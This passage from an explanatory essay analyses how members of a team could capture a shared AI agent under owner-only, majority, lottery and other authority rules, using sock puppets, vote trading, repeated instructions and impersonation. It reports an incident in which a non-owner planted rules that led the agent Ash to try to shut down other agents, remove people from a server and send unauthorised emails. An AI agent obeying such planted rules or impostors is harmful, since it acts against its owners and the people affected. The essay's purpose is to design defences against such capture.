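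The risk of being caught depends on the size of the group. Two newcomers would stand out in a five-person channel, so fake accounts are probably not worth the risk for Dev there, even under majority rule. A stranger who got caught on a large server would lose little more than an account.

*Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* expresses the same idea as a critical value. A Sybil attack is worthwhile only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of one identity, exceeds this critical value. If nobody gets caught, an attack that needs $k$ identities and raises the chance of success by $p$ has a critical value of $k/p$. For Dev this is 2 under majority rule and 10 in the lottery, where his first extra account raises Oslo's chance by 0.1.

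A member who can choose between several attacks will pick the one that leaves him best off. Suppose fake accounts would gain Dev 400 dollars after costs, and secretly trading a favour for Chloe's vote would gain him 350. If the team blocks every fake account, Dev will trade for Chloe's vote instead. He loses only 50 dollars by switching, and the agent still books Oslo.

### Seven rules and four attacks

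The table applies this reasoning to Ana's team, where three members want Lisbon and two want Oslo. It is analysis, not a summary of experiments. It assumes that every member can write to the agent, that Dev can get extra accounts into the channel, and that the agent follows its rule correctly except where noted. An asterisk marks a cell with some support from experiments or incidents involving AI models.

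| Authority rule | Extra accounts | Coordination | Repetition | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | Worthless | Worthless | Pays if the agent gives in* | Pays most: passing for Ana is enough* |
| Ranked roles | Can help only among equals | Can help only among equals, or with a senior ally | Pays if the agent gives in | Pays: a senior's name outranks Dev's own* |
| Invoker decides | Worthless | Worthless | Little | Pays only to borrow permissions |
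| Latest instruction | Little, unless the team caps messages | Some: allies take turns | Pays most* | Little |
| Majority | Two accounts win* | One switched vote wins | Worthless if code counts the votes | One stolen vote wins |
| Unanimity | Worthless | Needs all five to agree | Wears down people, not the agent | Dev must pass for three people |
| Lottery | Two accounts lift Dev from 1/5 to 3/7 | One ally lifts Oslo from 2/5 to 3/5 | Pays if members can demand a new draw | One stolen ticket lifts Oslo from 2/5 to 3/5 |

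Under an owner-only rule, Dev's extra accounts and allies have no vote, so his best attack is to impersonate Ana, the owner. The accounts could still help him indirectly by misleading Ana into thinking that most of the channel wants Oslo. She may then give the order herself, and no identity check would catch the deception.

A member may also get round the owner by writing the rules the agent follows, which doesn't require posing as the owner. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a non-owner suggested to the agent Ash that they write a constitution together for running its Discord channel. Ash then took instructions from the document across sessions. The non-owner later added "holidays" that prescribed particular behaviour, and Ash complied by trying to shut down other agents, removing people from the server and sending unauthorised emails.

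**Ranked roles** give an impostor more names to choose from, though some are less useful than others. Impersonating Ben, who ranks second, gets Dev the trip only if Ana says nothing. If the team settles ties within a rank by a vote, extra accounts can swing that vote.

**Invoker decides.** This rule lets any member who asks the agent make the decision, so Dev has little left to capture and would gain nothing from extra accounts. Members can still race to call the agent, since the first to do so gets a nonrefundable booking made. Impersonation is useful mainly to someone like Eli, who may need a colleague's permissions before the payment will go through.

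If the agent follows the latest instruction, Eli gains by posting often or, better, just before the agent acts. A second account adds nothing, because a new message replaces the earlier ones whichever account sends it. Dev and Eli could take turns, but that would mainly make each of them seem less of a nuisance.

Under majority rule, Dev can add two accounts, win over Chloe or vote from Chloe's account. But the team may notice the new accounts, Chloe may tell Ana about the offer, or Chloe may see a vote she never cast. A list of who voted for what therefore helps expose stolen votes, as long as the agent publishes it only after voting closes.

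If the agent judges the general opinion in a channel instead of counting votes, the first fake account may matter most, whereas in a count each account adds the same amount. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied discussions among ten AI agents. With one adversary in the group, an average of 44.8% of the honest agents privately ended up with its false answer, and with three adversaries 60.5% did. An attacker can also sway an informal judgment with an account that argues badly for the other side. Wikipedia calls such accounts "strawman socks" and lists them among the misuses of a second account.

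Under **unanimity**, one member can already block everything, so an extra account adds no power. But Dev can use one to object under a stranger's name and avoid the blame. The larger danger is a hold-up. If Lisbon is worth 100 dollars each to Ana, Ben and Chloe, Dev can demand favours worth up to 300 dollars for his consent. If Eli does the same, their combined demands may exceed what the trip is worth, and nobody goes. A single outsider whom the team admits by mistake can also block every booking.

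**Lottery.** Two extra accounts give Dev three of seven tickets instead of one of five, raising Oslo's chance to 57%. Winning over Chloe instead raises it to 60%. Demanding new draws works better than either. If Dev can call for another draw whenever Lisbon wins, the probability that Oslo wins within three draws is $1 - (3/5)^3$, or 78%.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna study a remedy for shared rewards that they call "pie shrinking with crowding", in which the total reward shrinks as more identities appear. A lottery could do this by halving every ticket's chance each time another account joins. Dev would then gain nothing from a second ticket. But with five honest members, each ticket would have a 1 in 16 chance of winning, and the agent would book nothing 69% of the time.

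Only five of the 28 cells have an asterisk, and the support for them is uneven. The evidence for the impersonation cell under the owner-only rule is the incident in which a false Chris took over Ash, and the evidence for the repetition cell is the reset of Ash's email account. For ranked roles, the evidence is that models give weight to claimed titles. For majority, the only evidence is that models followed larger groups. The evidence for the latest-instruction cell is mixed, because many models don't reliably follow the newest message. The coordination column isn't based on any experiments on group agents.

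### How a defence moves the attack

Suppose the team uses the latest-instruction rule and limits each account to three messages a day. Eli can no longer win by posting more often from his own account, but a second account gives him three more messages. The limit has therefore made sock puppets useful under a rule where they were almost useless.

Wikipedia has dealt with this problem for two decades. Readers see the newest version of an article, so two editors who disagree can keep undoing each other's work. Wikipedia's edit warring policy allows each person three reversals per page in 24 hours, counted across all their accounts. A fourth often leads to a block of at least 24 hours. Several reversals in a row count as one if no one else has edited in between.

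The limit has not kept extra accounts away. The Signpost's *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated* (2005) reports that a suspected second account reinstated another user's edit and was blocked for a week. Administrators also suspected that user of running an account that vandalised articles. After consulting a developer, one editor thought it more likely that somebody was trying to frame the user.

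Framing another member becomes attractive when the penalty for fake accounts falls on their supposed owner. Dev could open an account that looks like Ana's and use it to vote for Lisbon. If the team responded by suspending Ana's vote, Lisbon's lead would disappear. The team could cancel only the fake vote, but then a real cheat would lose nothing by trying. The team therefore needs strong evidence, such as the platform's login records, before it punishes anyone.

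When identity checks are strict, attackers use real people instead of fake accounts. The best record of this comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal share of rewards. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes every one to three weeks. Bots couldn't solve them, and hardly anyone could complete the test for more than one account at a time.

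Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked up a fifth of each participant's earnings, and withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status. A buyer could never be sure the seller wouldn't withdraw the money and make the account useless. So organisers, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers", rented people instead of buying accounts. In the best cases, they paid participants to keep passing the test and hand over their keys. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of accounts and took almost half of the rewards.

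Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so the finding runs against their interests. Idena had its puzzles from the start, so there is no earlier period without them to compare. It also paid people for having an account, as little as 2 to 14 dollars per round, which a team's agent would not do. Still, the finding shows that a network can verify that a real person is behind every account and yet fail to give each person an independent vote.

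The remaining route is to take over an account that has already passed the check. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital identity systems leave voters exposed to theft and coercion, and that these flaws may be insurmountable. If Ana's team admits only verified colleagues, Dev has to win over Chloe or use somebody's unlocked laptop. Both are harder than opening two accounts, so the check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

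### Legion: one robot with many drivers

People shared control of a single machine long before they shared AI agents. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) presented Legion, a system that let several online workers control one computer program as though they were a single user. The researchers hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared five ways of merging the workers' keystrokes and clicks.

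In the first task, workers drove a small robot with a webcam around obstacles to a tea kettle. About three workers were active at any moment, so the groups were roughly the size of Ana's team. In the second task, they copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials for each method and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes. The table adds the authority rule each method most resembles.

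| Legion's method | Closest authority rule | Robot trials completed | Average robot time | Spreadsheet trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo: one worker has control | Owner only | 4 of 10 | 56 s | not tested |
| Mob: every input goes straight through | Latest instruction | 8 of 10 | 206 s | not tested |
| Vote: the most popular input each second | Majority | 8 of 10 | 232 s | 0 of 10 |
| Active: a random worker, until he goes idle | Lottery | 10 of 10 | 166 s | 9 of 10 |
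| Leader: the worker who agrees most with the crowd | None of the seven | 10 of 10 | 102 s | 9 of 10 |

Solo was fast but failed whenever its one worker left. Voting failed completely on the spreadsheet because workers could fill in the cells in any order and rarely made the same move in the same second. A group agent should therefore use a vote to choose a plan, such as Lisbon in May, and then carry it out without a vote on every click.

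These results don't show which rule best resists capture, because all the workers had the same assignment and there is no sign that anyone wanted the robot to go somewhere else. But they did game the payment scheme. Workers could earn a bonus of up to ten cents, which depended partly on how closely they agreed with the crowd. When an early version showed them which input the crowd had chosen, they quickly learned to copy it. The gain was tiny, but copying was still worthwhile because it took no effort and carried no risk.

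Legion's voting method also gave more weight to workers who had agreed with the others in the past. After each round, worker $i$'s weight changed to

$$w_i' = \alpha\, w_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S_i} w_j$$

where $N$ is the number of voters, $S_i$ is the set of workers who made the same choice as $i$, and $\alpha$ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly old behaviour fades.

A team might borrow this idea to reward reliable members, but doing so would magnify the effect of fake accounts. Suppose Dev's two sock puppets always vote with him and Eli against the other three, everyone starts with equal weight, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each round multiplies an Oslo supporter's weight by 11/14 and a Lisbon supporter's by 10/14. After ten rounds, each Oslo supporter has about 2.6 times the weight of each Lisbon supporter. If the team then removed both sock puppets, Dev and Eli would still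 outvote the other three by 5.2 to 3.

### Twitch Plays Pokémon: anarchy and democracy

In February 2014, a far larger crowd played a single video game together. An anonymous developer streamed Pokémon Red on Twitch and let viewers control its one character by typing commands in the chat. *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019) analyses the records of the event, which lasted 17 days and drew more than a million players.

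At first, the game carried out commands in the order they arrived and ignored any that came in while the character was moving. This was close to a latest-instruction rule, and it gave saboteurs great power. On one path along a ledge, a single "down" at the wrong moment sent the character back towards the start. A lone player can cross the area in under two minutes, but the crowd took more than 15 hours. Among the most active players, about 7% pressed "down" suspiciously often, and for 1% it made up more than half of their commands. Honest players also slowed the crossing, because the video ran 20 to 30 seconds behind the chat and they often reacted too late.

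On the sixth day, after a long delay at a puzzle, the developer introduced voting. The game counted commands for a few seconds and carried out the most popular one. Many players hated this and protested with a command that repeatedly opened and closed the menu. Within about three minutes, its use rose from four times a minute to over 300. The game stalled for more than eight minutes, and the developer withdrew the change. The protesters had made the vote useless by choosing a valid option. Members could do the same to a group agent that lets them put anything on the ballot.

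Two hours later, the developer let players vote on which rule to use. "Democracy" needed 75% of the votes to start, a threshold later raised to 80%. "Anarchy", the original system, returned once support for democracy fell below 25%, later 50%.

Nearly 400,000 people took part in this contest over the rest of the game. Of these, 54% voted only for democracy, 28% only for anarchy and 18% for both. Even if everyone in the last group had sided with democracy, its share would have been 72%, just short of the original threshold. These people were not all online together, so the totals don't show the split in any single vote, but they help explain why a minority got its way for most of the game.

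The majority also had trouble keeping democracy after voting it in. Its supporters stopped voting on the rule and started playing, while the anarchists kept voting and brought the old system back. Democracy lasted longer when its supporters learned to keep voting, but then they had less time to play. Ana's team would have the same problem if its choice of Lisbon stood only as long as people kept repeating it.

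Some players may also have been fake. Diplomatic Courier's *Anarchy vs Democracy* mentions several spam attacks in favour of anarchy by automated accounts, which it presumes a single user or a small group controlled. If so, the attackers were targeting the vote that chose the rule rather than any particular move, which makes sense because whoever controls the rule doesn't have to win each decision separately.

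### Mixing the rules

No single rule suited every task in either crowd. Lasecki and colleagues suggest letting a system switch between methods, for example by passing everyone's input through most of the time and handing control to a leader when the crowd might split. A group agent can likewise choose its rule according to how much harm an action could do and whom it affects.

**Reversible choices that affect everyone** can be decided by majority vote. If Dev captures the vote on when to hold the weekly meeting, he benefits only until the others notice and move it back. A low $G$ makes most attacks pointless, so the team can accept a rule that is fairly easy to manipulate.

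**Irreversible actions**, such as nonrefundable payments and deletions, should require approval from both the owner and a second person. The Pokémon crowd had no such safeguard when it accidentally released 12 of its creatures, including some of its strongest. If Dev has a one-in-ten chance of fooling Ana and the same chance of fooling Ben, and their mistakes are independent, his chance of fooling both is one in a hundred. Their mistakes won't be independent if both rely on the same forged invoice, so Ana might check the destination against the team's vote while Ben contacts the hotel about the price.

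**A member's own data** should stay under that member's control. If Chloe's calendar shows a medical appointment, a four-to-one vote shouldn't let the agent send it to a client. Extra accounts don't help an attacker here, and anyone who impersonates Chloe gets only Chloe's data.

Some data belongs to several people. In 2013, Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen, in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, proposed rules for photos that show more than one person. The photo's owner can choose to decide alone, require everyone's consent or follow the majority. A further option asks each person whether to allow access and how sensitive the photo is, from 0 to 1. Access goes ahead only if

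$$\frac{\text{number who allow it}}{\text{number of people}} > \text{average sensitivity}$$

This rule sensibly requires more agreement for more private material, but members can exaggerate how sensitive an item is. Suppose three of the five people in a team photo would allow the agent to publish it, and all five rate its sensitivity at 0.5. The agent publishes the photo because the share in favour, 0.6, is higher than the average rating. If Dev, one of the two who object, raises his rating to 1, the average rises to 0.6 and the photo stays private, so his rating has worked as a second vote. Hu and colleagues leave a full defence against collusion for later work.

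One photo-sharing scheme uses a stricter rule when someone reshares another person's photo. Both the new sharer's settings and the original group's decision must allow access. An agent could apply the same rule when it copies a note from the team's private channel into one that clients can read.

Under a mixed rule, attackers can also target the decision about which rule applies. Dev could describe a nonrefundable booking as a "hold", or split a large bill into payments small enough to avoid the second signature. Code should therefore classify each action by the tool it uses and the terms of the purchase, and add up related payments. The team also needs a rule for changing the rules. If a simple majority could abolish the second signature, Dev's two extra accounts would be enough to do it.

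### Objections to mixed rules

Mixed rules are more complicated, and people make mistakes with complicated rules. Models also performed worse in earlier tests when they had more ranks and conflicts to handle. Hu and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme based on bids and taxes because ordinary users would struggle to understand it. A team can hide much of the complexity by attaching each rule to a tool, so that the payment tool always asks for two people's approval and nobody has to remember why. Somebody still has to maintain the settings, which isn't worth doing for a group of friends whose agent only suggests restaurants.

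The owner may also abuse her position. If every payment needs Ana's approval, she can block a trip to Oslo even after losing a fair vote. The team could let a majority replace her as a signatory when she refuses to carry out a recorded decision, but that would make fake votes useful again. Ana can also change the agent's configuration, so every other rule binds her only as long as she leaves it in place. Hu and colleagues let a photo's owner choose the method for settling conflicts, so an owner who knew how the others had voted could pick the method that gave her the answer she wanted. A team can at least set its rules before a dispute begins and have the agent announce every change to them. Requiring two administrators to approve each change gives stronger protection, but the team could be unable to change its rules if one of them leaves.

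The last objection is that extra approval takes time. Suppose a wrong booking would lose the team the full 1,500 dollars of a nonrefundable trip, and waiting for Ben's signature adds 40 dollars to the fare. Waiting is then worthwhile if the signature lowers the chance of a wrong booking by more than 2.7 percentage points. Waiting for a signature would rarely be worthwhile for a taxi. The team can let the agent pay small bills with one member's approval, up to a daily limit on the total.
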